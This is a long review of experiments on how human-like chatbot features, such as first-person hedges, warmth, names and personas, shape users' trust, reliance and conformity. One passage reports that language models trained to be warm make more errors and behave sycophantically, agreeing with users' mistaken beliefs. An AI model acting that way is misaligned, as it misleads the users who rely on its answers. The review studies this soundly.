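*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared first-person and impersonal expressions of doubt in a study of 404 people. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Most also had access to answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were right for four questions and wrong for the other four. One group saw these answers without hedges. In two other groups, half the answers were hedged, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it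 seems like"). A fourth group had no AI answers. The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
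| Intention to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Anthropomorphism (1–5) | 3.07 | 3.00 | 3.13 | – |

Compared with people who saw no hedges, those who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often, got more answers right and had less confidence in the system. An exploratory analysis suggests that they were more accurate because they accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. With impersonal hedges, the differences were in the same directions but smaller, and none was statistically significant.

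In a direct comparison, the two groups with hedges did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, so the experiment does not show that first-person hedges work better. The only significant difference was in intention to use the system, which was lower for the first-person group.

Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group even suggests the opposite, that impersonal hedges lowered agreement more. People who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones. In the first-person group, agreement fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not a significant drop. First-person doubt may have made people more cautious about the whole system, including its unhedged answers, while impersonal doubt mainly affected the answers it accompanied. This would also explain why only the first-person group became less willing to use the system. But Kim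 and colleagues did not set out to test that explanation, and the differences are small enough to be noise.

People who had no AI answers did best, with 74.2% correct. About 93% of them searched the internet for answers, compared with 19% of those who saw the AI's answers without hedges. This is good evidence that people will let a chatbot replace their own search, but it doesn't show that AI makes people less accurate in general, because the researchers chose questions that the AI got wrong half the time.

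Anthropomorphism hardly varied between the groups. As in the Levaquin experiment, saying "I" did not make the system seem more human. If the pronoun has an effect, it may come from what the sentence means and not from an impression that a person is behind it. Kim and colleagues would not dismiss the choice of pronoun, because they cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which reliance on a system called ShapeBot depended on whether it said "I think" or "ShapeBot thinks".

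Users' reliance on an answer seems to depend far more on how much doubt its opening phrase expresses than on whether the phrase uses "I". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after various opening phrases. Only 4% did so after either "I'm not sure, maybe it's" or "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's", compared with 92% after either "I'm completely sure it's" or "With high certainty it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between these doubtful and confident phrases is 88 points.

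Reliance was also lower for "I'm pretty sure it's" (52%) than for "I would answer it's" (68%), although both contain "I". Designers who want to change how often people rely on a chatbot would therefore do better to adjust how confident it sounds than which pronouns it uses.

### Companions, machines and product descriptions

People also learn what to think of language models from advertisements, news reports and the way companies describe their products. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such messages in two experiments. They made three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion, and differed mainly in one section. The machine video explained how a model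 generates text, the tool video described the tasks models are good for, and the companion video presented models as potential social partners with intentions of their own.

In the first experiment, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge watched one of the videos or none, then rated how far language models possess each of forty mental capacities, including having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video attributed more of these capacities to the models than any other group. The machine and tool videos did not change these beliefs but did affect other attitudes, including trust in the models' output.

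A second experiment with 604 people, nine months later, gave the same result for mental capacities. It also tested how people used a model's answers when they looked up facts. The machine video made people less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. The companion video changed beliefs about models' minds, but the clearest change in reliance came from the machine video, which did not change those beliefs. This does not fit easily with the usual account, in which a cue affects deference by making users attribute human qualities to the system. A short explanation of how models produce text may have made people more watchful for errors without changing how human they thought the models were.

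Suggestion may partly explain the companion video's effect on the capacities participants attributed to language models. Participants had just watched a video describing models as having intentions and were then asked whether models have intentions. Some may have repeated what they had heard or given the answer they thought the researchers expected. The finding also concerns beliefs about language models in general, not how people respond when a particular chatbot introduces itself as a companion.

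Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, studied trust instead of mental capacities. They wrote short pitches for sixteen fictional AI products, each in two versions. The human-like version described the product using words such as "know", "decide", "tell" or "neurons", and the plain version avoided such language. Participants saw pairs of products of the same kind, such as two legal advisers, with one pitch in each version, and chose the product they would be more likely to trust for their own use.

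Across two studies with 954 people in total, participants chose the product with the human-like description 2,544 times and the one with the plain description 2,441 times. That is a 51% share for the human-like descriptions, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points if each choice counts as independent. Any average effect of human-like wording on trust in this kind of choice is very small. The result was the same when other participants judged which product would give its users better output.

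Preferences varied between products. For recommendation systems and personal assistants, people chose the human-like description about 56% of the time. This preference persisted across both studies, even though Inie and colleagues changed the kind of human-like language between them, so that a product that "knew" things in the first might "monitor" them in the second. This suggests that the type of product mattered more than the particular metaphor. For drones, people favoured the plain description in the first study but had almost no preference in the second.

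The study's design may have limited how much the human-like verbs in the pitches could affect participants' choices, because the two products in a pair did different things. Many participants explained their choice by what would happen if the product failed. One said they would trust AI more to transport goods than to transport people. Others distrusted both products and picked the less dangerous one. A choice between two descriptions of the same product would be a more sensitive test, although it would make the purpose of the study obvious.

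### Should chatbots say "I"?

In 1993 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman advised against letting computers call themselves "I". He also objected to verbs that imply thought, such as "know" and "understand". The argument against "I" is that it suggests a self that a program does not have, and people who accept the suggestion may overestimate what the program can do. The word can also obscure responsibility, since users who read "I made a mistake" may blame the chatbot and forget the company that built it. Nass and Moon wrote in 2000 that users could tell a computer was not a person partly because it did not call itself "I". Language models do call themselves "I", so users no longer have that cue.

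*Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, Association for Computational Linguistics, 2025) studied how people would make a chatbot's output less human-like. The 350 American participants each read four exchanges between a user and a language model, marked whatever seemed human-like in the model's output and rewrote it. The 700 exchanges came from several public datasets, and two participants assessed each one.

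At least one of the two participants found something human-like in about 80% of the outputs. Cheng and colleagues drew on the rewrites and earlier research to list 28 kinds of change, 15 of which did not appear in the earlier papers. Participants almost always treated "I" as a sign of a sense of self. They also objected to "we" when it seemed to include the chatbot among humans, and removed customer-service phrases, unrequested advice and questions about the user's opinions.

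This seems to contradict the Levaquin experiment, where "I" made no difference to anthropomorphism. But Cheng and colleagues told people to look for human-like words, and their participants noticed the pronoun. Cohn and colleagues asked only for a general impression after twenty answers. People can recognise "I" as human-like when they examine a text but overlook it when they want to know how long to cook a chicken. The texts also differed. Many of Cheng and colleagues' texts contained claims of opinions, memories or physical experience, while "Here's what I found" claims very little.

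Cheng and colleagues showed which features people consider human-like, but did not measure whether the rewritten versions changed trust, reliance or disclosure. Of the eleven earlier papers they found that proposed changes to a system's output, only five tested whether the changes made it seem less human-like.

Removing the pronoun can also leave the misleading part of a sentence intact. One participant changed a chatbot's claim that it was a young teenager from 2008 to 2012 to say that it was a "young AI" during those years. The new version makes clear that the speaker is a machine but still gives it an invented past. Other rewrites changed the meaning. When a chatbot wrote that it couldn't be both benevolent and a dictator, one participant turned this into a statement about AI chatbots and another into a statement about dictators in general. A rule against using "I" would not settle which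 of these the chatbot should write instead.

A more practical reply to Shneiderman is that "I" can help express doubt. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, part of the company's design guidance, recommends first-person hedges to discourage overreliance and cites the experiment by Kim and colleagues. It also warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with a product's users. One of its examples is "I am 60% confident that", although Kim and colleagues tested only hedges without numbers. Their results support hedging more strongly than the choice of "I", since first-person and impersonal hedges had similar effects on agreement and accuracy.

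Cohn and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, recommend that designers consider alternatives to "I". They base this on the small rise in perceived accuracy that "I" produced for medication, but the fall it produced for careers would support the opposite advice. They also suggest using a voice only when the model is likely to be right, or making the voice sound uncertain when it isn't. Speech slightly raised perceived accuracy in their experiment, so there is more reason to be careful with speech than with "I".

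Making a chatbot less human-like could even increase overreliance. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, many participants deleted words such as "maybe" and "probably" from factual answers because they saw doubt as a human trait. A chatbot edited this way would seem more like a machine, but it would also lose the hedges that made people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues less likely to accept wrong answers.

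## How names, warmth and conversational style affect trust

Most chatbots have a name, and many greet users warmly, use emojis and ask friendly questions. Companies usually combine these cues, and a warm manner can change a chatbot's answers as well as its tone, so it is hard to tell what affects trust. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, report two studies with 3,500 people in ten countries. They call both studies experiments, but only the second randomly assigned people to different versions of a chatbot.

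### What people notice in a chatbot

In the first study, 1,100 people spent about four minutes chatting in their own language with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on everyday topics such as food. The chatbot's instructions stopped it from claiming to be human or to have a body or emotions. About 68% of participants still rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely human-like, and 75% rated it as at least somewhat conscious.

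Participants also described in their own words what made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% mentioned how well it understood their point of view, and 23% mentioned how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, and equally few mentioned warmth. The high rating for consciousness may therefore come more from being asked about it than from anything participants had noticed. These percentages are rough because a language model sorted the comments into categories, and even the two human coders who checked a sample often disagreed. However, coding errors are unlikely to explain a gap between 32% and 0.5%.

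### Two sets of cues

The second study drew on these comments. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited 400 people in each of six countries (Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States) and told everyone that they were talking to a language model. The researchers varied two sets of cues independently, which gave four versions of the chatbot with about 600 users each.

One set covered surface design. In the human-like setting, the chatbot had a name (Alex, or a local equivalent) and a person emoji, used informal language, and sent replies of varying length after uneven delays, like a person typing. In the machine-like setting, it had a robot emoji and gave quick, neutral, uniform replies. The other set covered sociability. On the high setting, the chatbot expressed empathy and warmth, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. On the low setting, it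 kept to facts and the task.

Participants rated the chatbot 0.386 points more human-like on a five-point scale when its surface design and sociability cues were both on the human-like setting than when neither was. Surface design alone added 0.204 points and sociability alone added 0.181. Together these nearly equal the combined effect, so neither set of cues seems to have strengthened or weakened the other.

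The experiment cannot show what a name does on its own, because the surface design also included emoji, slang and delayed replies. *Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) divides human-like cues into perceptual, linguistic, behavioural and cognitive ones, and the design mixed at least the first three. The delays may well have mattered more than the name, given how many people in the first study mentioned the speed of replies.

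### Staking points on a chatbot

After the chat, participants played a trust game with the AI. Each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to the AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many of those to return. For example, if a participant sent 40 points, the AI received 120. The participant finished with 120 points if the AI returned 60, or 60 points if it returned nothing. Sending points paid off only if the AI returned more than a third of what it received.

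People sent almost as many points to the most human-like chatbot as to the least human-like one, or almost the same number (d = 0.002). With about 600 people in each group, the 95% interval for d runs from roughly −0.11 to 0.12, and equivalence tests ruled out effects of 0.2 or more in either direction. In Bayesian comparisons between versions, the data were 12 to 35 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly overall either.

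The same cues did affect how many messages people sent. Users of the most human-like version sent more than users of the least human-like one (d = 0.25). This doesn't necessarily mean they felt closer to it, because a chatbot that asks follow-up questions gets more replies.

The trust game has an important limitation. The researchers told participants that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points, which is a good reason to be cautious however friendly the chatbot has been. An investment game also doesn't measure whether people believe what a chatbot tells them.

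Schimmelpfennig and colleagues may also have excluded some of the people most likely to respond to the cues. They removed about 1,200 participants, a third of the total, mostly for failing attention checks. This is normal practice, since people who click at random only add noise, but Reeves and Nass expected social responses to be strongest in people who are tired or busy.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues attribute the result to perceived competence. The human-like versions scored higher on seven of ten attributes, but not on competence, intelligence or consciousness. In their view, people trust an AI when they think it is capable and shares their goals, and human-likeness increases trust only if they hold those beliefs. This explanation fits the ratings better than it fits the game, where getting points back depends on the partner's fairness and hardly at all on its skill. It is also untested,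 because the experiment did not vary the chatbot's competence.

### Brazil, Japan and differences between countries

The averages could hide opposite effects in different countries. In Brazil, human-like design made people more inclined to use the chatbot again and to see it as a potential friend, and they reported trusting it more. In Japan, people who used the version with human-like surface design but low sociability reported less trust and were less inclined to use it again or see it as a friend. Both trust findings come from people's ratings, not from the points they staked.

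Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people in Japan expect more of human-like machines because they are familiar with them. A chatbot that falls short may then seem fake, an example of the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at something almost human. Xiao and colleagues similarly warn against making a system appear more human than its abilities justify.

The decline in trust among Japanese participants may have simpler explanations. It appeared in the version that combined slang and a person's name with a purely factual manner, which would be an odd combination in any language. Japanese also marks politeness in its grammar, so casual speech from a stranger may have seemed rude. Japanese participants did not rate the most human-like version as significantly more human-like than the least human-like one, so their lower trust is weak evidence that human-likeness itself reduces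 trust. According to the paper's abstract, human-like design increased anthropomorphism in all the countries sampled, but the combined effect was significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States.

The country results are exploratory because each version had only about 100 users per country. With groups of that size, the margin of error for d is about ±0.28, and a true effect of 0.2 would reach significance less than a third of the time. The researchers also made 108 comparisons, testing three human-like versions against the machine-like one on six outcomes in six countries. About five of these would be significant by chance even if the cues had no effect.

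A significant result in Brazil and a nonsignificant one in Germany would not show that the two countries differ. To show that, the effects would have to differ from each other by about 0.4 standard deviations. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues wrote an analysis plan in advance, but an upload problem kept them from registering it before they collected the data. They present the country results as a description of variation, not as firm conclusions about any country.

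The first study found a larger difference between countries, but in perceived human-likeness, not trust. People in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria rated the same chatbot's human-likeness at 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.29 in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States (d of about 0.6). Ratings tended to be higher in countries culturally more distant from the United States, but with only ten countries this correlation was not significant. People in some countries tend to give higher ratings whatever the question, which could also explain the gap.

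### Warmth and perceived competence

In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, by contrast, warmth raised trust. Their 115 participants, mostly students in Los Angeles, each had eighteen exchanges with chatbots based on Google's Gemini 2.0. The researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence for 58 participants, and its cognitive empathy (understanding a person's point of view) and affective empathy (sharing a person's feelings) for the other 57. Each trait had a minimal, a medium and a maximal level. Every participant met all nine combinations of their two traits and rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two exchanges.

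The table gives the difference in average rating between the minimal and maximal levels of each trait.

| Trait varied | Human-likeness | Perceived competence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.40 | +0.60 |
| Competence | Not significant | +2.97 | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | Not significant | Not significant |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did. The three traits that made the chatbot seem more competent also raised trust. Affective empathy made it seem more human but not more competent, and did not raise trust. This pattern fits Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' claim that trust depends on perceived competence, but it is only suggestive because it rests on four traits and Kadambi and colleagues did not test whether perceived competence caused the gains in trust.

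Another result from Kadambi and colleagues fits the explanation less well. If human-likeness increased trust only in a chatbot that people considered competent, warmth should have raised trust more when competence was high. They found no sign of this (p = 0.90), although their sample of 58 people was too small to rule it out.

Part of the link between warmth and trust may come from the model's instructions, which defined warmth as including friendliness, kindness, sincerity and "trustworthiness". The warm chatbot was therefore instructed to seem trustworthy as well as friendly, so the test did not isolate the effect of friendliness.

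### Why the two experiments can both be right

The most likely reason the results differ is that the two experiments compared different levels of warmth. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, almost all the increase in trust came between minimal and medium warmth, with no detectable increase from medium to maximal. The least sociable chatbot in the six-country experiment was factual, but not necessarily cold. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues note that GPT-4o is sociable by default, which makes their experiment a conservative test. All versions of their chatbot may already have been warm enough that more warmth made no difference. If so, coldness could reduce trust even though making an already warm chatbot friendlier does not increase it.

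People also notice differences more easily when they can compare. Each Los Angeles participant met several warmer and colder chatbots in turn, whereas participants in the six-country experiment met only one. *The Artificial Personality Model* gave each participant a single version because direct comparison can exaggerate differences. Most people use one or two chatbots and do not rate nine in a row, so the one-version design is closer to ordinary use. However, users can make a direct comparison when a company suddenly makes a familiar chatbot colder.

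The measures of trust also differed. Participants answered the broad question "To what extent do you trust this AI?" alongside questions about the chatbot's warmth and competence, and a good impression on one question can easily affect the answers to the others. A general good impression has less room to influence how much money people risk on a partner whose goal is to keep it.

The topic of conversation probably explains less of the difference. Kadambi and colleagues assigned people to talk with a chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. The more personal topics made the chatbot seem more human-like but had no detectable effect on trust. But all four topics involved asking for information or advice, which gave participants more reason to judge the chatbot's competence than a few minutes of talk about favourite foods would.

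Neither experiment shows what happens when people have more at stake. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that their result may not extend to medical or financial advice, or to emotional support in a crisis. Their study also used only one model, text without voice, and a single short session.

### When a warmer tone changes the answers

Both experiments changed the chatbot's manner by giving a language model different instructions, which can also change what it says. People may trust a warm chatbot more because they like its tone or because it agreed with them more often. They may trust it less because its answers were worse.

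In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

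On average, the warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 8.6 points for medical questions and 4.9 for general knowledge. When the user expressed sadness, the average gap grew to 11.9 points. The warm models were also more sycophantic, meaning they more often agreed with a user's mistaken belief. When the question included such a belief, for example that the capital of France is London, the gap was 11 points.

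To test whether any extra training would raise error rates, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models had not simply become less capable, since they did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. They also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only slightly, to 7.0 points.

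Instructing a model to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects than training it to be warm. Schimmelpfennig et al. and Kadambi et al. did something closer to instruction, so the problem is probably smaller in their experiments. It may still be present, because instructions alone lowered one model's performance by as much as 14 points when users stated mistaken beliefs. Conversations about biology or healthy living also contain many more facts to get wrong than conversations about food preferences.

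A warm but less accurate chatbot could gain or lose users' trust. Users who notice its mistakes should trust it less, but many won't notice, and some will be pleased that it agrees with them. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. Ibrahim and colleagues tested models, not their users, so their results do not show how much trust would change.

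### The same content in a different style

A study can isolate the effect of tone by keeping the content fixed and varying only the tone. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) came close to doing this with 407 people. Participants read about a flood barrier planned for a fictional city and about experts' advice to set aside money for its risks. They then questioned an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued against the experts using the same prepared arguments for everyone. The warm version added greetings, emojis and praise such as "Great question", which the neutral version left out. Some participants also received explanations that drew on their work, studies or hobbies.

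Without these personal explanations, the warm assistant was less persuasive than the neutral one. Adding them restored its persuasiveness but didn't make it more persuasive than the plain, neutral assistant. People who trusted the assistant more were more likely to be persuaded, but Yazan and colleagues found no sign that warmth affected persuasion by changing trust. This is evidence against the idea that a friendly tone is persuasive in itself, but praise and emojis are a superficial kind of warmth and may have sounded like a sales technique in a discussion of a flood budget.

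In its third experiment, *The Artificial Personality Model* also limited how far content could vary by instructing every version of a chatbot to follow the same sequence of checks. The 135 German-speaking participants asked the chatbot whether three emails were phishing, meaning attempts to trick the reader into giving away information. The most machine-like style was modelled on a greeting like "Human recognised", while the most human-like style opened with "Hey" and a smiley. Average ratings of machine-likeness fell from 4.06 to 2.30 between these two versions, but trust in the chatbot's recommendation did not differ significantly (p = 0.80).

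This result agrees with the six-country experiment but adds little to it. The two groups had only 24 and 36 members, so the experiment could have missed an effect of half a standard deviation. The researchers discarded their main trust questionnaire because its questions did not measure the same thing consistently, leaving only one question, about the recommendation. The average answer was between 1.09 and 1.17 in every group. If the scale began at 1, nearly everyone gave the same answer, and no change of style could have made much difference.

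A more human style can also be unpleasant. In another experiment from the same paper, 172 people asked chatbots with different kinds of humour for film recommendations. Sarcastic, teasing humour lowered satisfaction to 2.77, compared with 3.68 for a chatbot with no special personality. Friendly humour scored 3.51, so it did not improve on the plain chatbot either.

*The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) compared eight conversational personalities that differed in attitude, authority and reasoning. Trust did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.06), but because the result was borderline and each version was tested on only a fraction of the roughly 360 participants, the study is not good evidence that personality does not affect trust.

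Some attempts at closeness seem to reduce trust. *CompanionSim* (2026) tested the effects of many separate chatbot behaviours on people's ratings. When a chatbot made claims about its relationship with the user, people found it less likeable and less human-like, and trusted it less both emotionally and as a source of information. With so many behaviours tested, some effects could be due to chance, but this one appeared in all four ratings. People also liked the chatbot less, and trusted it less as a source of information, when it disclaimed human qualities or described itself as an AI. Users may dislike both kinds of statement because both turn the conversation away from what the user asked and towards the chatbot.

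## Accepting wrong answers, following advice and complying with requests

Trust ratings don't measure what users do with a chatbot's answers. A user may believe a chatbot's false answer, give up a judgement after hearing its advice, or do what it asks. A human-like cue could affect one of these behaviours and not the others. Even when behaviour changes, the cue may not be the reason, because the content of the answer and how unsure the user was beforehand also affect what they do.

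### False health claims in a chatty style

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) tested whether a conversational style makes false information more believable. The 477 participants were told that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a list, and it replied with false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One of its claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

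Participants found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. With about 240 people per style, an effect as small as d ≈ 0.18 would be statistically significant, so the result does not by itself imply a large effect. The higher average rating also doesn't mean that most people believed the claim about ginger. Because every answer was false, the experiment cannot show whether the conversational style made people worse at telling true claims from false ones or just more inclined to believe what they read.

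Liao and Sundar attribute the effect to the negative machine heuristic, the preconception that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A conversational style made people less likely to see the assistant this way, and they then trusted it more. In an earlier conference abstract about the same experiment, Liao and Sundar said instead that the style made people feel they were dealing with a social being. Both explanations could be true, but they are less certain than the effect. It is also unclear why seeming better at detecting emotions should make an assistant more believable about chemotherapy.

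The experiment also tested four ways of handling verification. Some participants had no way to check the answer, and some saw only a small icon warning that it might be incorrect. The other two groups had a button that showed whether evidence supported the answer. One group had to click it to continue, and the other could ignore it. Nearly half of those with the optional button clicked it, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State news report. The warning icon alone did not help, and trust fell only among people who clicked a button.

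People chose whether to click, and many who did may have already doubted the answer. Their low ratings may therefore partly reflect that doubt rather than the effect of clicking. The compulsory button is better evidence because people were randomly assigned to use it, but it probably worked because it showed them that the claim had no support. The experiment doesn't show how people would react to a check that confirmed a true answer or led them to more misinformation.

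### Warmth and wrong answers

*The Decision to Verify*, by the same three researchers as *Personalized to Persuade*, let 199 people consult any website or chatbot, as they could outside an experiment, while they answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to each question, and three of the six were wrong. A warm version of the chatbot gave the same answers as a neutral one but added emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!" A browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

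People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's (p = 0.03). Under the published model, someone who would accept half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about two thirds of the warm one's, though this estimate is imprecise (95% interval 52% to 80%).

The paper presents this as evidence that warmth leads to overreliance. But the estimated effect on agreement with correct answers was nearly as large and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The effect across all answers, the most direct test of the paper's hypothesis that warmth increases agreement, was not significant (p = 0.077). If warmth had an effect, it probably made people slightly more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong.

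Warmth also had no significant effect on how many questions people got right, even when the chatbot was wrong. This is possible because each question had four options, so some people who accepted the warm chatbot's wrong answer might otherwise have chosen another wrong answer.

Warmth also did not change how often people checked answers. Checking seems to have been a habit people already had, since 82 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots less in general were more likely to check. The people who clicked the optional button in Liao and Sundar's experiment may also have been those who check most things.

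Visiting ordinary websites did not make people more accurate, perhaps partly because of the questions used. The researchers chose questions on which sources conflict, and gave the chatbot the most common misleading answer in search results. Anyone who looked up the answer was quite likely to find the same mistake.

People's doubts predicted agreement much better than the chatbot's tone did. They were far less likely to accept an answer if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, and somewhat more likely to accept a wrong one if they had little confidence in their own answer. However, they gave these ratings after answering, so some may have rejected the chatbot's answer first and then decided that the question was too hard for it.

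A persona might still affect checking in other settings. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) had 57 people search for health information with one of two personas that differed in warmth and formality. They report signs that the persona affected how often people used the source pages. They also report signs that its effect on checking depended on how well people understood health information, but this finding is fragile because it relies on differences among so few participants. The experiment also can't separate the effects of warmth and formality.

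### Changing an answer after advice

Researchers usually study advice by asking people a question, showing them an adviser's answer and letting them revise their own. They then count how often people switch to the adviser's answer when the two answers differ. This excludes cases in which the person and the adviser already had the same answer.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, used this procedure to study how attributing different human qualities to a language model relates to taking its advice. They asked 410 American adults forty questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. Participants believed the advice came from ChatGPT, but it was taken from earlier participants' answers. When the advice conflicted with their own answer, they switched 58% of the time.

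Participants also rated ChatGPT's consciousness and twenty other mental capacities from 1 to 100. The twenty ratings fell into two groups, intelligence (such as reasoning and memory) and experience (such as happiness and fear). People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often. In the published model, people who rated its intelligence 25 points higher (about one standard deviation) switched their answers about eight percentage points more often.

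People who attributed more feelings to ChatGPT took its advice slightly less often. This link was weak (p = 0.042 in the planned analysis), although a Bayesian analysis supported it more strongly. The data were about fifty times more likely if attributing consciousness to ChatGPT had no correlation with taking its advice than if the correlation was positive.

People who saw ChatGPT as more conscious were no more likely to take its advice, even though they said they trusted it more in general (r = 0.25). Measuring only trust would have given the misleading impression that believing a chatbot is conscious makes people more deferential.

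These are correlations, because Colombatto and colleagues did not vary what people believed about ChatGPT. Those who considered it intelligent may have found it reliable in the past, or may have known less about the populations of countries. The type of question probably matters too. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a perceived capacity for emotion could have more influence when people want advice about relationships or mental health.

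Even so, the results count against the idea that every human quality attributed to a chatbot increases deference. A persona that makes a chatbot seem to have feelings may not make people more willing to accept its factual claims. Kadambi and colleagues similarly found that affective empathy made a chatbot seem more human without raising trust.

A machine can also seem authoritative without any human-like cues. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) report seven experiments in which people watched a human and an AI make choices, such as which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern. Although both performed identically, people thought the AI was more confident, whether the researchers called it a robot or a computer algorithm. The gap between the AI and the human was smaller for judgements about emotions.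 One experiment showed that the impression of confidence depends on how capable people already believe the agent is. If people think a plain machine is sure of its answers, a more human persona may add little to its influence on factual questions, and could even reduce it.

### Faces, names and agreement between advisers

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people gave an obviously wrong answer on 37% of trials after everyone else in the room had given it. Studies that replaced the other people with robots have had mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports that Brandstetter and colleagues found no significant conformity to robots, Salomons and colleagues did find it, and Vollmer and colleagues found that children conformed while adults tended to resist.

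Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested whether human-like cues make people conform more to a panel of three AI advisers. Japanese-speaking participants each made fifty predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. After each initial prediction, they read the advisers' predictions and reasons and could change their answer. The plain advisers had no identity, while the human-like ones had a face photo, a name and a conversational tone. In a separate check, people saw the human-like advisers as having more personality, emotion and intentions of their own.

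The table shows how often people switched to the majority's answer when it differed from theirs. The last two columns split the plain panel's results by whether all three advisers agreed.

| Prediction | Plain panel | Human-like panel | Plain panel, unanimous | Plain panel, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 64% | 63% | 84% | 44% |
| Reoffending | 40% | 41% | 56% | 28% |
| Dating | 45% | 52% | 63% | 35% |

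The human-like cues had no significant effect on switching in any of the three tasks. Each group had only about thirty people, so the comparisons for individual tasks are weak. Averaged over the three tasks, the difference is about two percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −5 to +10. A large effect is unlikely, but a modest one remains possible. Tsuchiya and Baba recruited the human-like group after the plain one, so participants were not randomly assigned to panels.

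Agreement between the advisers mattered much more. People were 28 to 40 percentage points more likely to switch to a unanimous panel than to the majority of a divided one. The researchers did not assign agreement at random, so the unanimous cases may have been easier. But unlike a name and a face, agreement between advisers is also a reason to think that they are right.

Giving reasons can also have a large effect on conformity to an AI. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports an experiment on moral decisions in which people conformed more to an AI that explained its recommendation than to one that did not (d = 0.80). Conformity to the AI that gave reasons did not differ significantly from conformity to other people.

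The same experiment suggests that people conform to an AI somewhat differently from how they conform to other people. Participants gave their answers aloud and also wrote them on a private form. In the group influenced by other people, 56% of the spoken answers differed dramatically from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group that received an AI's reasons and 0.8% in the group that received only its recommendation. Participants apparently went along with other people in public while privately disagreeing. They had little reason to do that with an AI, so those who followed it had probably changed their minds.

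Reasons are part of an answer's content, but they can also make an adviser look like an expert, even when they are unsound. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists as possible causes of overreliance both social features, such as empathy and follow-up questions, and signs of expertise, such as citations and a confident tone. The experiments on switching give more support to signs of expertise. However, none of them compared good reasons with bad ones in an equally confident style, so they don't show how much of the effect depends on the argument itself.

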